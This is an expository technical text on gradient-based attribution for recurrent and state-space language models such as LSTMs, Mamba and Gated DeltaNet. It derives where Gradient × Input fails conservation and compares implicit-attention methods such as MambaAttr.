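# Gradient-based attribution for recurrent and state-space language models

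## Recurrent models, state-space models and attribution scores

An attribution method gives each token in a language model's input an attribution score, a number for how much that token contributed to a chosen output. If a model labels a film review as negative, the scores show which words pushed the model towards that label and which pushed against it. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, applied several attribution methods to a small model's negative label for one review sentence. Every method gave the word "disgusting" a positive score, but their own method concentrated the scores on "so" and "disgusting", while others spread them more widely. Because methods can agree on the obvious word and still differ on the rest of the sentence, a user needs some way to choose between them.

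Gradient-based methods compute attribution scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which standard training software already supplies. The procedure is the same for every differentiable model, but the quality of the result depends on the architecture. Models that carry a running memory from token to token are harder to attribute well because, within such a layer, an early token can reach a late output only through a long chain of memory updates, and the tokens themselves determine how much each update keeps, writes or erases.

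### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, each embedding has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 248,000 entries, according to the model card. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and a final linear layer turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

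*From Markov to Laplace* (2025), which studies how Mamba models learn from context, uses a very small model. Each token is either 0 or 1 and passes through an embedding, a Mamba layer, a small feed-forward network and a linear layer to produce a logit and then a prediction. Attribution usually goes through the same steps in reverse, from one logit, or the difference between two, back to the embeddings.

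A language model needs some layers that move information between positions. In a transformer, attention layers do this by comparing the current token with every earlier one, which requires a cache that grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a hidden state, a memory of fixed size that it updates at each token and reads to produce its output.

### The LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the classic recurrent design for language. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write its update as six equations. With $x_t$ for the input at token $t$, $y_{t-1}$ for the layer's previous output, and the usual tanh activations, they are:

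$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{new content}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
y_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
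$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$ are learned. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate is a quantity that the layer computes from its input and multiplies with a signal to control how much of the signal passes. The input gate scales new content entering the cell state, the long-lived part of the memory. The forget gate scales the old cell state, keeping a stored value whole at 1 and erasing it at 0. The output gate scales what leaves the cell.

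The current token enters these equations four times, once as content and three times through gates. Each gate also depends on the previous output $y_{t-1}$, so earlier tokens influence the gates too, and the LSTM's memory affects its own updates.

### Selective state-space models

State-space layers drop that feedback. In the form that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use, one layer starts from $h_0 = 0$ and computes

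$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

Given the coefficients $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, the new hidden state is a linear function of the old one, with no tanh in between. In older state-space models, such as S4, the coefficients are the same at every token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made them depend on the current token and called the result a selective state-space model.

Mamba runs this update separately for each channel (each dimension of the vectors inside the layer). For one channel, $x_t$ is a single number and $h_t$ is a short list of numbers. The layer computes a step size $\Delta_t$, a write vector and a read vector from the current token. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, keeps the step size positive. The matrix $A$ is learned and is the same for every token, so the token affects $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ only through the step size. Because the entries of $A$ are normally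 negative, a large step drives $A_t$ towards 0, and the current token's input largely replaces the previous state. A small step leaves $A_t$ near 1 and $B_t$ near 0, so the state barely changes.

Gu and Dao prove that this generalizes the gates of older recurrent networks. Take a hidden state with one number, set $A=-1$ and the write coefficient to 1, and let $z_t$ be a linear function of the token. Then $A_t = \exp(-\mathrm{softplus}(z_t)) = 1-\sigma(z_t)$, and the update becomes

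$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

A single gate $g_t$ now does the work of the LSTM's input and forget gates together.

A token can thus affect the output in two ways. On the direct path, the token's content, the value $x_t$, enters the memory and is read out at later positions. On the gate path, the token changes the coefficients that control how memory is written, kept or read. For example, a full stop might carry almost no content but still cause a layer to clear what it had stored about the previous sentence. Designers of attribution methods have to decide whether this gating effect counts as a contribution.

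### The Mamba block

Gu and Dao wrap the selective update in a block and stack copies of it to form the whole model. Inside a block, the computation runs in this order:

1. A linear projection widens each token's vector, by a factor of two in their experiments, and produces two versions of it, one for a main branch and one for a gate branch.
2. In the main branch, a short convolution mixes each position with a few positions just before it.
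3. The activation function SiLU, $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, follows. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.
4. The state-space scan applies the selective update along the whole sequence. It takes its coefficients from the output of the previous step, so the convolution gives nearby earlier tokens some say in them.
5. A multiplicative output gate scales the result: the block multiplies the scan's output by the gate branch after that branch has gone through its own SiLU.
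6. A second projection returns the vector to its original width, and the block adds it to its input. Normalization layers between blocks keep the vectors at a steady scale.

The output gate in step 5 resembles the gates inside the scan, but it acts on one position at a time and cannot hold or move information along the sequence. Gu and Dao's Selective Copying task, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among filler, illustrates the difference. The Mamba block reached 56.4% accuracy with S4's fixed memory coefficients in the scan and 99.8% with token-dependent ones. A plain architecture with token-dependent coefficients but no output gate reached 97.0%. Nearly all of the benefit on this task therefore came from making the scan's memory coefficients depend on the tokens, which also complicates attribution.

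### Gated DeltaNet

A related family of layers stores its memory as a matrix $S_t$ that associates keys with values. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, multiplies the whole matrix by a decay factor $\alpha_t$ and adds a new pair, $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$. Gated linear attention does the same with a separate decay for each dimension of the key. Both can only fade old entries and add new ones on top. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, add a correction:

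$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

For a key of length 1, looking up $k_t$ after this update returns $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ times the old value plus $\beta_t$ times the new one. When $\beta_t$ is near 1, the layer overwrites what it had stored at that key, while content at perpendicular keys is only multiplied by $\alpha_t$. Yang and colleagues tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on finding a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2% and Mamba-2 56.2%. For attribution, the correction means that a token can also remove an earlier token's value from memory.

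### Attribution scores from gradients

Let $F$ be the output that someone wants to explain, such as the logit of the predicted word, and let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$. The plain gradient $\partial F/\partial e_i$ is a list of derivatives, one for each dimension of the embedding. It predicts how $F$ reacts if the embedding moves by a small amount $\delta$:

$$F(e_i+\delta) - F(e_i) \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{i,k}}\,\delta_k .$$

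The length of this list gives one number per token, but a length is never negative, so it measures sensitivity without direction. Gradient × Input keeps the sign. It multiplies each derivative by the embedding's own value in that dimension and adds up the products:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{i,k}}\, e_{i,k}.$$

Attribution scores satisfy conservation if they add up to the quantity they explain, here $\sum_i R_i = F$. Arras and colleagues note that each score can then be read as the share of the output that one input contributed. The sum is rarely exact in practice because a network's bias terms add to the output without belonging to any token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply the same requirement to each layer separately, so the total score at a layer's output must equal the total at its input. Checking this shows which layer causes a mismatch.

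Sometimes the goal is to explain a difference between outputs. One then chooses a neutral reference input, such as all-zero embeddings or a row of mask tokens, and divides the change $F(\text{input}) - F(\text{reference})$ among the tokens. Conservation here means that the scores add up to this change. The scores for the same sentence depend on the reference, because a model may produce quite different outputs for zeros and for mask tokens.

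### Small changes and shares of the output

People use attribution to answer two questions that are easy to confuse: how the output would respond to a small change in a token, and how the output score divides among the tokens. The plain gradient addresses small changes, by definition. Gradient × Input looks like a division of the output, but in general it too describes a small change. It equals the rate at which $F$ grows as one scales up the embedding of token $i$ and leaves the others alone:

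$$R_i = \left.\frac{d}{ds}\,F(e_1,\dots,s\,e_i,\dots,e_n)\right|_{s=1}.$$

For a linear function without biases, $F=\sum_i w_i\cdot e_i$, the Gradient × Input scores are $R_i = w_i\cdot e_i$ and sum to $F$. A scan with fixed coefficients, as in S4, is linear in its input, so Gradient × Input divides that step's output exactly among the inputs. A selective scan is not linear in its input, because its coefficients depend on the same tokens they multiply.

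The smallest example has two inputs, a content value of 3 and a gate value of 0.5, and its output is their product, 1.5. The derivative is 0.5 with respect to the content and 3 with respect to the gate, so Gradient × Input assigns 1.5 to each. Both scores correctly describe the effect of small changes, since increasing either input by 1% increases the output by 1%. But they are wrong as shares of the output, because they add up to 3, twice the output.

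Calculus alone does not determine how to split the 1.5. One could argue that a gate only regulates and credit all of it to the content, or give half each to the content and the gate. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a backward pass that divides the output score among the inputs. It uses a local rule for each kind of layer, and the choice of split is explicit in these rules.

Neither reading matches an edit to a real text, because tokens are discrete and a word can't be made 1% stronger. Deletion tests remove or mask tokens in order of their scores and measure the output. These are large changes that may also alter every later memory update, so a method can correctly estimate the effect of small changes and still do poorly on deletion tests.

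### Recurrent layers in current language models

When Gu and Dao published *Mamba*, nearly all large language models were transformers. Many open models of 2025 and 2026 are hybrids, which alternate a few attention layers with a larger number of recurrent ones. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain this design as a trade-off between compute and recall. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while a fixed-size hidden state needs little compute but is poor at recalling exact details. The team trained 72 models with different recurrent layers and different proportions of attention. More attention clearly improved recall but hardly changed general language ability, and they recommend three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer.

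Several developers have settled at or near that range. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.5*, describes an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters that combines Gated DeltaNet with attention. Qwen's smaller version has 32 layers, in eight groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3 as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, built on Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet. The model uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. NVIDIA chose Mamba-2 for the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), citing less computation for attention and a smaller cache.

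Some hybrids are also small enough for academic laboratories. On 30 November 2026, the research institute Ai2 released five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, each with 80% Gated DeltaNet layers and 20% attention layers. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes the training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could follow how attribution scores change during training.

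In a hybrid, only a minority of the layers have attention weights, and the remaining layers do more than compress old text. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B prompts that contained a small dictionary and a question about one entry. They copied the output of one block of recurrent layers from one prompt into another that asked about a different entry. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model answered the question from the first prompt. The attention layers performed the lookup, but the recurrent layers had determined what to look up, so an explanation based only on attention weights would omit that step. Gradients pass through both kinds of layer, so they are an obvious tool for hybrids, provided the signal is still usable after passing through the recurrent layers.

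## How Gradient × Input is computed through a recurrence

Training software computes the gradient of a recurrent layer with backpropagation through time, which goes through the memory updates in reverse, from the last token to the first, and multiplies the derivatives of the steps. According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019), Gradient × Input needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many words the sentence has. But the software returns only the total derivative for each embedding dimension, which mixes the effect of a token's content with the effect of its gates. Writing out the steps is necessary to separate these effects and to see why the scores often fail to add up to the output.

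### Backpropagation through time

Take one channel of a selective state-space layer, and suppose that the output $F$ depends on this layer only through its last output, $y_T = C_T h_T$. Write $\lambda_t$ for the derivative of $F$ with respect to the hidden state $h_t$. The backward pass starts at the last token and moves back one update at a time:

$$\lambda_T = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_T}\,C_T, \qquad \lambda_{t-1} = \lambda_t A_t .$$

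Repeating the second step until token $i$ gives

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_T}\; C_T\, A_T A_{T-1}\cdots A_{i+1}.$$

Whatever token $i$ left in memory thus reaches the output multiplied by the retention coefficients of every later token and by the read coefficients of the last one. Token $i$ itself enters the update $h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$ in three places: as the value $x_i$, inside $A_i$ and inside $B_i$. For any token before the last, the product rule gives one term for each:

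$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \underbrace{\lambda_i B_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\lambda_i\left(\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial x_i}h_{i-1} + \frac{\partial B_i}{\partial x_i}x_i\right)}_{\text{gate path}} .$$

The last token has one more gate-path term, $\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_T}\frac{\partial C_T}{\partial x_T}h_T$, because it also sets the read coefficients $C_T$ used to compute $y_T$. An earlier token's read coefficients affect the layer's output only at that token's position, so they can influence the final prediction only through higher layers.

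The term with $\partial A_i/\partial x_i$ describes forgetting. For one memory entry, $A_t = \exp(a\Delta_t)$, and the constant $a$ is negative in the stable layers that Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models*, analyse. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,A_i\,\frac{\partial \Delta_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

If a larger $x_i$ means a larger step, this is negative, and the token shrinks everything stored before it. The size of the effect depends on $h_{i-1}$, the memory just before the token. A full stop can therefore have a large forgetting term after a long sentence but none at the start of a text, where there is nothing to erase and the gate path acts only through what the token writes and reads.

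In a real layer, the two paths also differ in how many channels they reach. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, point out that Mamba computes its coefficients from all channels together but runs the scan in each channel separately. Within the scan, the direct path therefore stays inside one channel, while through the gate path a change in one channel can alter what every other channel keeps, writes or reads.

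The backward recursion is this short because Mamba's coefficients depend on the current token and not on the hidden state. When the gate depends on the past state, the recurrence becomes nonlinear, and the factor that carries the derivative back one step is no longer just $A_t$. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) compares small models that differ only in whether the gate depends on the past state.

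The LSTM has this complication, since its gates depend on the previous output $y_{t-1}$. With the equations given earlier, and with the previous output gate held at its value, the derivative of one cell state with respect to the one before it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = \operatorname{diag}(f_t) + \Big[&\operatorname{diag}\big(i_t(1-z_t^2)\big)U_z + \operatorname{diag}\big(z_t\,i_t(1-i_t)\big)U_i \\
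&+ \operatorname{diag}\big(c_{t-1}f_t(1-f_t)\big)U_f\Big]\operatorname{diag}\big(o_{t-1}(1-\tanh^2 c_{t-1})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term is the forget gate, the route by which a stored value persists. The bracket contains the routes by which the old cell state changes the layer's output, which then changes the new content and the gates at the next token. *h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) makes the same division for the full LSTM, writing each backward step as the sum of a cell-state matrix and a matrix for all remaining routes. The paper takes derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but a token's derivative passes through the same routes. Multiplying these sums over many steps produces a term for every possible combination of the two matrices. The entries of the second matrix grow with the weights, so when the weights are large, the mixed terms can far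 outweigh the term for the cell-state route alone.

Kanuparthi and colleagues also tested which route matters for long memory by randomly blocking the remaining routes during training, which weakens them on average. On a task that requires copying symbols after a delay of 300 steps, ordinary LSTMs reached at best about 82% accuracy, while LSTMs trained with the blocking reached about 100%. This suggests that an LSTM's raw gradient can hide the component that carries information over long distances, although the experiment is evidence about learning rather than attribution.

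### What conservation requires

Now fix the coefficients, as in S4, so that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every token and the gate path disappears. Unrolling the update from $h_0=0$ gives

$$y_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} C A^{T-i} B\, x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_i} = C A^{T-i} B .$$

*WaveSSM* (2026) derives the same power of $A$ for the derivative of the final hidden state. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives exactly the terms of the sum, so the Gradient × Input scores add up to $y_T$.

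This is a special case of Euler's rule about scaling. If multiplying all inputs by a positive number $s$ multiplies the output $F$ by $s^k$, then $\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}x_i = kF$. A linear layer without biases has $k=1$, so its attributions sum to its output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves the same for networks of bias-free linear layers and ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero. If the network has biases, the rest of the output is the sum of each bias times the output's derivative with respect to that bias.

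With token-dependent coefficients, the direct-path terms still conserve:

$$\sum_{i=1}^T \lambda_i B_i x_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_T}\,C_T\sum_{i=1}^T A_T\cdots A_{i+1}B_i x_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_T}\,C_T h_T = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_T}\,y_T .$$

The right-hand side is the Gradient × Input score of the layer's output, so the layer conserves the total score. The full gradient also contains the gate-path terms, and their sum is the error in conservation. This error can be positive or negative, and it is zero only if the terms cancel.

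The split is easy to compute because a Mamba layer is linear along each realized trajectory (*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, 2026). One can run the model once, take the ordinary gradient, and then take a second gradient with the coefficients from that run held constant. For a single layer, the second gradient is the direct path, and subtracting it from the ordinary gradient leaves the gate path.

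### A worked example with two tokens

The one-gate recurrence that Gu and Dao derived from Mamba is small enough to do by hand. Let the gate depend directly on the token:

$$g_t = \sigma(x_t), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

with $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 1$ and output $h_2$. The first token opens its gate almost fully, $g_1 = 0.982$, and stores $h_1 = 3.928$. The second token has $g_2 = 0.731$, so the layer keeps 26.9% of the old memory:

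$$h_2 = 0.269\times 3.928 + 0.731\times 1 = 1.056 + 0.731 = 1.787 .$$

The sigmoid's derivative is $g(1-g)$, which gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial x_1} &= (1-g_2)\big[g_1 + g_1(1-g_1)x_1\big] = 0.269\,(0.982+0.071) = 0.283,\\
\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial x_2} &= g_2 + g_2(1-g_2)(x_2-h_1) = 0.731 - 0.576 = 0.155 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Multiplying by the inputs, 4 and 1, yields scores of 1.132 and 0.155. They add up to 1.288, about 28% less than the output.

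Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the second token's gate path. A slightly larger $x_2$ opens the gate further, which writes more of the second token into memory (+0.197) but erases more of the first (−0.772). The net effect of −0.576 cancels most of the 0.731 that the second token contributes as content. The first token's gate path contributes only +0.076 because its gate is already almost fully open and there is no earlier memory to erase.

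Arras, Osman and colleagues describe another method, occlusion, which scores each word by setting its embedding to zero and recording how far the output falls. It needs a new forward pass for every word. In the example, setting $x_1$ to zero leaves $h_2 = 0.731$, a drop of 1.056. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output to 1.964. The layer loses 0.731 of content, but the gate moves back to 0.5, so the layer keeps half of the old memory instead of 26.9%, which adds 0.908.

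| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1.056 | 0.731 | 1.787 |
| Gate path | 0.076 | −0.576 | −0.500 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.132 | 0.155 | 1.288 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | 1.056 | −0.177 | 0.880 |

Gradient × Input and removal give token 2 opposite signs, though both are computed correctly. As $x_2$ increases from 0, the output falls until about $x_2 = 0.77$ and then rises. Gradient × Input is positive because it uses the slope at $x_2 = 1$, where the output is rising. Removal gives a negative score because it compares the outputs at $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the output is still lower at 1.

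Only the direct-path row adds up to the output, yet it gives token 2 a positive score, +0.731, even though removing that token would raise the output. Scores can therefore satisfy conservation, meaning that they sum to the output, without predicting what an intervention does. Kakati and Puhan (2026) make the same point in *MambaLIFT*, which develops an attribution method for a Mamba-style image model. They also planted errors in their code to test their checks. One error, a wrong derivative for the SiLU activation, left conservation intact, and only a comparison with the true gradient exposed it.

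### Three failures of conservation in Mamba

A complete Mamba block has nonlinear steps outside the scan. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the total Gradient × Input score before and after each step in the block and found three steps where the totals differ.

The first is the SiLU activation, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. Differentiating the product gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}x = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\big(\sigma(x)+x\sigma'(x)\big)x = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2 .$$

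The last term is the excess, which appears because $x$ acts both as the signal and, through the sigmoid, as its own gate. Gradient × Input therefore gives the correct score multiplied by $1 + x(1-\sigma(x))$. For positive $x$, the overstatement never exceeds about 28% and disappears as $x$ grows large. The relative error can be larger for negative $x$. At $x=-1$ the score is only 27% of what it should be, and at $x=-2$ the activation outputs −0.238 while the method assigns +0.182. Every score below about $x=-1.28$ has the wrong sign because the slope of SiLU is negative there. The amounts are small, but each block applies SiLU in both of its branches, in every channel and at every token.

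The selective scan is the second place. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues first append $x_t$ to the hidden state, so that the read coefficients become a function of the state. This leaves the layer's output unchanged and makes the steps easier to compare. Writing $\mathcal{R}(v)$ for the total Gradient × Input score of a quantity $v$, and $\theta_t$ for the coefficients $(A_t, B_t, C_{t-1})$, they obtain

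$$\big[\mathcal{R}(h_{t-1})+\mathcal{R}(x_t)\big] - \big[\mathcal{R}(y_{t-1})+\mathcal{R}(h_t)\big] = \sum_{u\,\in\,\{x_t,\;h_{t-1}\}} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_t}\,\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial u}\,u .$$

The left-hand side is the mismatch between the two totals, and the right-hand side is the gate path for one step of the scan. The scaling rule shows how large the mismatch can become. When a layer writes and reads a token at the same position, the token enters the product at least three times, as the value, in the write vector and in the read vector. With the step size held fixed and no biases, Gradient × Input gives this contribution three times its actual size. For a token that a later position reads, the factor is two. The step size has a further effect, as in the two-token example, where the sum came out too small.

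At the output gate, the third place, the block multiplies the scan's result $z_A$ by a gate signal $z_B$ that it computes from the same input. Suppose that the other two problems are out of the way, so that both factors are locally linear in $x$. Each factor then passes the full score back to $x$:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \underbrace{\mathcal{R}(z_A)}_{\text{through the scan}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{R}(z_B)}_{\text{through the gate}} = 2\,\mathcal{R}(y), \qquad \text{since } \mathcal{R}(z_A) = \mathcal{R}(z_B) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,z_A z_B .$$

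The score doubles, but only for the part of the signal that goes through the block, not the part that takes the skip connection around it. If every other step conserved the score, a route through the gates of three blocks would be scored eight times too high, while a route along the skip connections would be scored correctly. The doubling therefore changes the tokens' relative scores as well as their total, so halving everything at the end would not correct it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fix all three failures by treating selected factors as constants in the backward pass.

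Normalization layers cause a further mismatch, already known from transformers. They rescale a vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the output, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilizing constant in the formula. This is the $k=0$ case of the scaling rule, so the Gradient × Input scores across such a layer sum to zero, whatever its output.

In trained models the combined effect is large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores against the model's output for Mamba-130M on film reviews and for an image model of the same family, and found severe mismatches. Kakati and Puhan measured the gap in two sizes of VMamba, another image classifier. The median error of Gradient × Input was 82% of the output in the smaller model and 86% in the larger one. These versions of VMamba have no output gate, so doubling at the gate cannot explain the gap. The scan,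 activations, normalization layers and biases are all possible causes, and the mix of causes may differ in a language model with output gates.

### The scan as an implicit attention matrix

Ali and colleagues reach the direct path from another starting point. They unroll the scan to show that it computes weighted sums over earlier tokens, as attention does. For three tokens in one channel,

$$
\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3\end{pmatrix} =
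\begin{pmatrix}
C_1B_1 & 0 & 0\\
C_2A_2B_1 & C_2B_2 & 0\\
C_3A_3A_2B_1 & C_3A_3B_2 & C_3B_3
\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3\end{pmatrix},
$$

and in general $y_t = \sum_{j\le t} M_{t,j}\,x_j$ with

$$M_{t,j} = C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j .$$

The matrix $M$ is the layer's implicit attention. Its upper triangle is zero because later tokens cannot affect earlier outputs. In Mamba, the product of retention coefficients equals $\exp\!\big(A\sum_{k=j+1}^{t}\Delta_k\big)$, so an earlier token's contribution to the state decays with the total step size of the tokens after it, not just their number.

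A transformer's softmax makes its attention weights positive and makes each row sum to 1. Implicit attention has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and its rows can have any sum. Ali and colleagues plot rescaled absolute values of the matrices. These plots can be misleading because they remove the signs and make Mamba's matrices look much like a transformer's.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in several current hybrids, can be unrolled in the same way. If the layer reads its memory with a query vector $q_t$, then the value $v_j$ that token $j$ stored enters the output with the weight

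$$\beta_j\,k_j^\top\left[\prod_{s=j+1}^{t}\alpha_s\big(I-\beta_s k_sk_s^\top\big)\right]q_t ,$$

with the factors in order of position. When a later token uses the same unit-length key with $\beta_s = 1$, its factor removes exactly the direction in which $v_j$ was stored, and the weight drops to zero. An overwritten token then has no direct path to the output through this layer.

Differentiating the unrolled scan shows what the matrix leaves out:

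$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_j} = M_{t,j} + \sum_{k\le t}\frac{\partial M_{t,k}}{\partial x_j}\,x_k .$$

The first term is the direct path. The sum is the gate path, through which token $j$ changes the weights of other tokens as well as its own. $M$ is exact for the text that the model has just processed, but it treats the weights as fixed and does not show which tokens set them. In the two-token example, its last row is $(0.264,\ 0.731)$, and multiplying by the inputs gives the direct-path scores, 1.056 and 0.731. The matrix does not show that token 2 suppressed the weight of token 1.

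A weight alone is a poor attribution score. In this row, token 2 has the larger weight, but token 1 contributes more because its value is four times as large.

### Attention rollout and MambaAttr

A trained model has one of these matrices for each channel of each layer. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, which double to 2,048 inside the block (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025, *LaTIM*). That makes about 98,000 matrices for a single sentence. Ali and colleagues adapted two techniques from transformers to reduce these matrices to one score per token.

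Attention rollout averages the matrices of a layer over its $D$ channels and adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection. It then multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

$$\bar M^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} M^{(\ell,d)}, \qquad \rho = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar M^{(\ell)} .$$

Each entry of $\rho$ is a sum over all routes from one token to another through the stack, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Ali and colleagues wrote this for image classifiers and use the row of a special classification token. Language models of this kind predict from the last position, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the last token's row for text.

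Rollout is simple, but it discards information. It averages over channels, so positive and negative channels can cancel. It also ignores the values, so in a one-layer version of the two-token example the scores would be 0.264 and 1.731, with the much higher score going to the token that contributes less. And because the formula doesn't depend on a particular output, rollout gives the same scores for why the model predicted "good" as for why it did not predict "bad".

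The gradient-weighted version addresses this last problem. Ali and colleagues call it Mamba-Attribution, and later papers use the short name MambaAttr. It chooses one output, takes its gradient with respect to each block's output before the skip connection, averages this over the channels to get $\bar G^{(\ell)}$, and uses it to weight the averaged matrix:

$$\bar M^{(\ell)} = I + \left(\bar G^{(\ell)} \odot \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} M^{(\ell,d)}\right)^{+}.$$

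The plus sign sets negative entries to zero, and the product over layers is taken as before. This method builds on a transformer method that uses the gradients of the attention weights themselves and scores from relevance propagation. Ali and colleagues instead take the gradient after the output gate so that it reflects both the scan and the gate. They replaced the relevance scores with the plain attention matrix because it gave better maps in their trials.

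MambaAttr's scores depend on the chosen output, but they can't show that a token counted against that output, because the method drops negative entries. It also averages gradients and weights separately before multiplying them. If one channel has gradient +1 and weight +1, and another has −1 and −1, both channels support the output, but both averages are zero and so is the score. The gradient passes through the gates of later blocks and so captures some of their effect on a block as a whole, but the weights that link one token to another come from the direct path alone.

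### Adding the convolution and the output gate

The matrix $M$ describes only the scan, whose inputs are already mixtures of neighbouring tokens after the convolution. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend it to nearly the whole block by turning each remaining step into a matrix:

$$y = Hx, \qquad H = G\,M\,Z\,K .$$

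From right to left, $K$ is the short convolution, a matrix whose rows are shifted copies of the filter. $Z$ is a diagonal matrix of the sigmoid values in SiLU, treated as constants. $M$ is the scan, and $G$ is a diagonal matrix of output gate values. Mamba-2 needs one more diagonal matrix for the normalization after the gate. Wolf and colleagues omit biases and linear layers that do not mix tokens, and they give similar formulas for two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. Rollout and MambaAttr then work as before, with $H$ in place of $M$.

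An ablation with a vision model compared attribution scores with the outlines of objects in images. Leaving out the convolution lowered pixel accuracy the most, from 79.6% to 70.0%. Leaving out the gate lowered it to 75.1%, and leaving out SiLU hardly changed it. Agreement with an object's outline is only indirect evidence that the scores match what the model uses, and text has no equivalent outlines.

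The larger matrix treats all the factors behind the three conservation failures as constants, so the entries of $Hx$ add up to the block's output, apart from the omitted biases. The drawback is that all the credit goes to the main branch, and a token gets none for opening the output gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead give each branch half the credit.

Pitorro and Treviso want a contribution vector for each pair of tokens, so that the values count as well as the weights. SiLU makes this difficult because it is applied after the convolution and is not additive. If two neighbouring tokens contribute +1 and −1 to the convolution, their sum is 0 and SiLU outputs 0. Applying SiLU to each part separately gives 0.731 and −0.269, which add up to 0.462. Treating the sigmoid as a constant, as Wolf and colleagues do, would give +0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct value of 0.

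Pitorro and Treviso tried several additive approximations, including Taylor expansions, and found that applying SiLU to each part separately produced the smallest error. They also trained a version of Mamba without this activation, which makes the decomposition exact, and report that it performed as well on the task. After separating the parts, they pass each one through the scan, the output gate and the final projection. The length of the resulting vector can serve as an unsigned score. Projecting the vector onto the output direction of the predicted word instead gives a signed score for that prediction.

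## Why gradients fade, saturate and become noisy in these models

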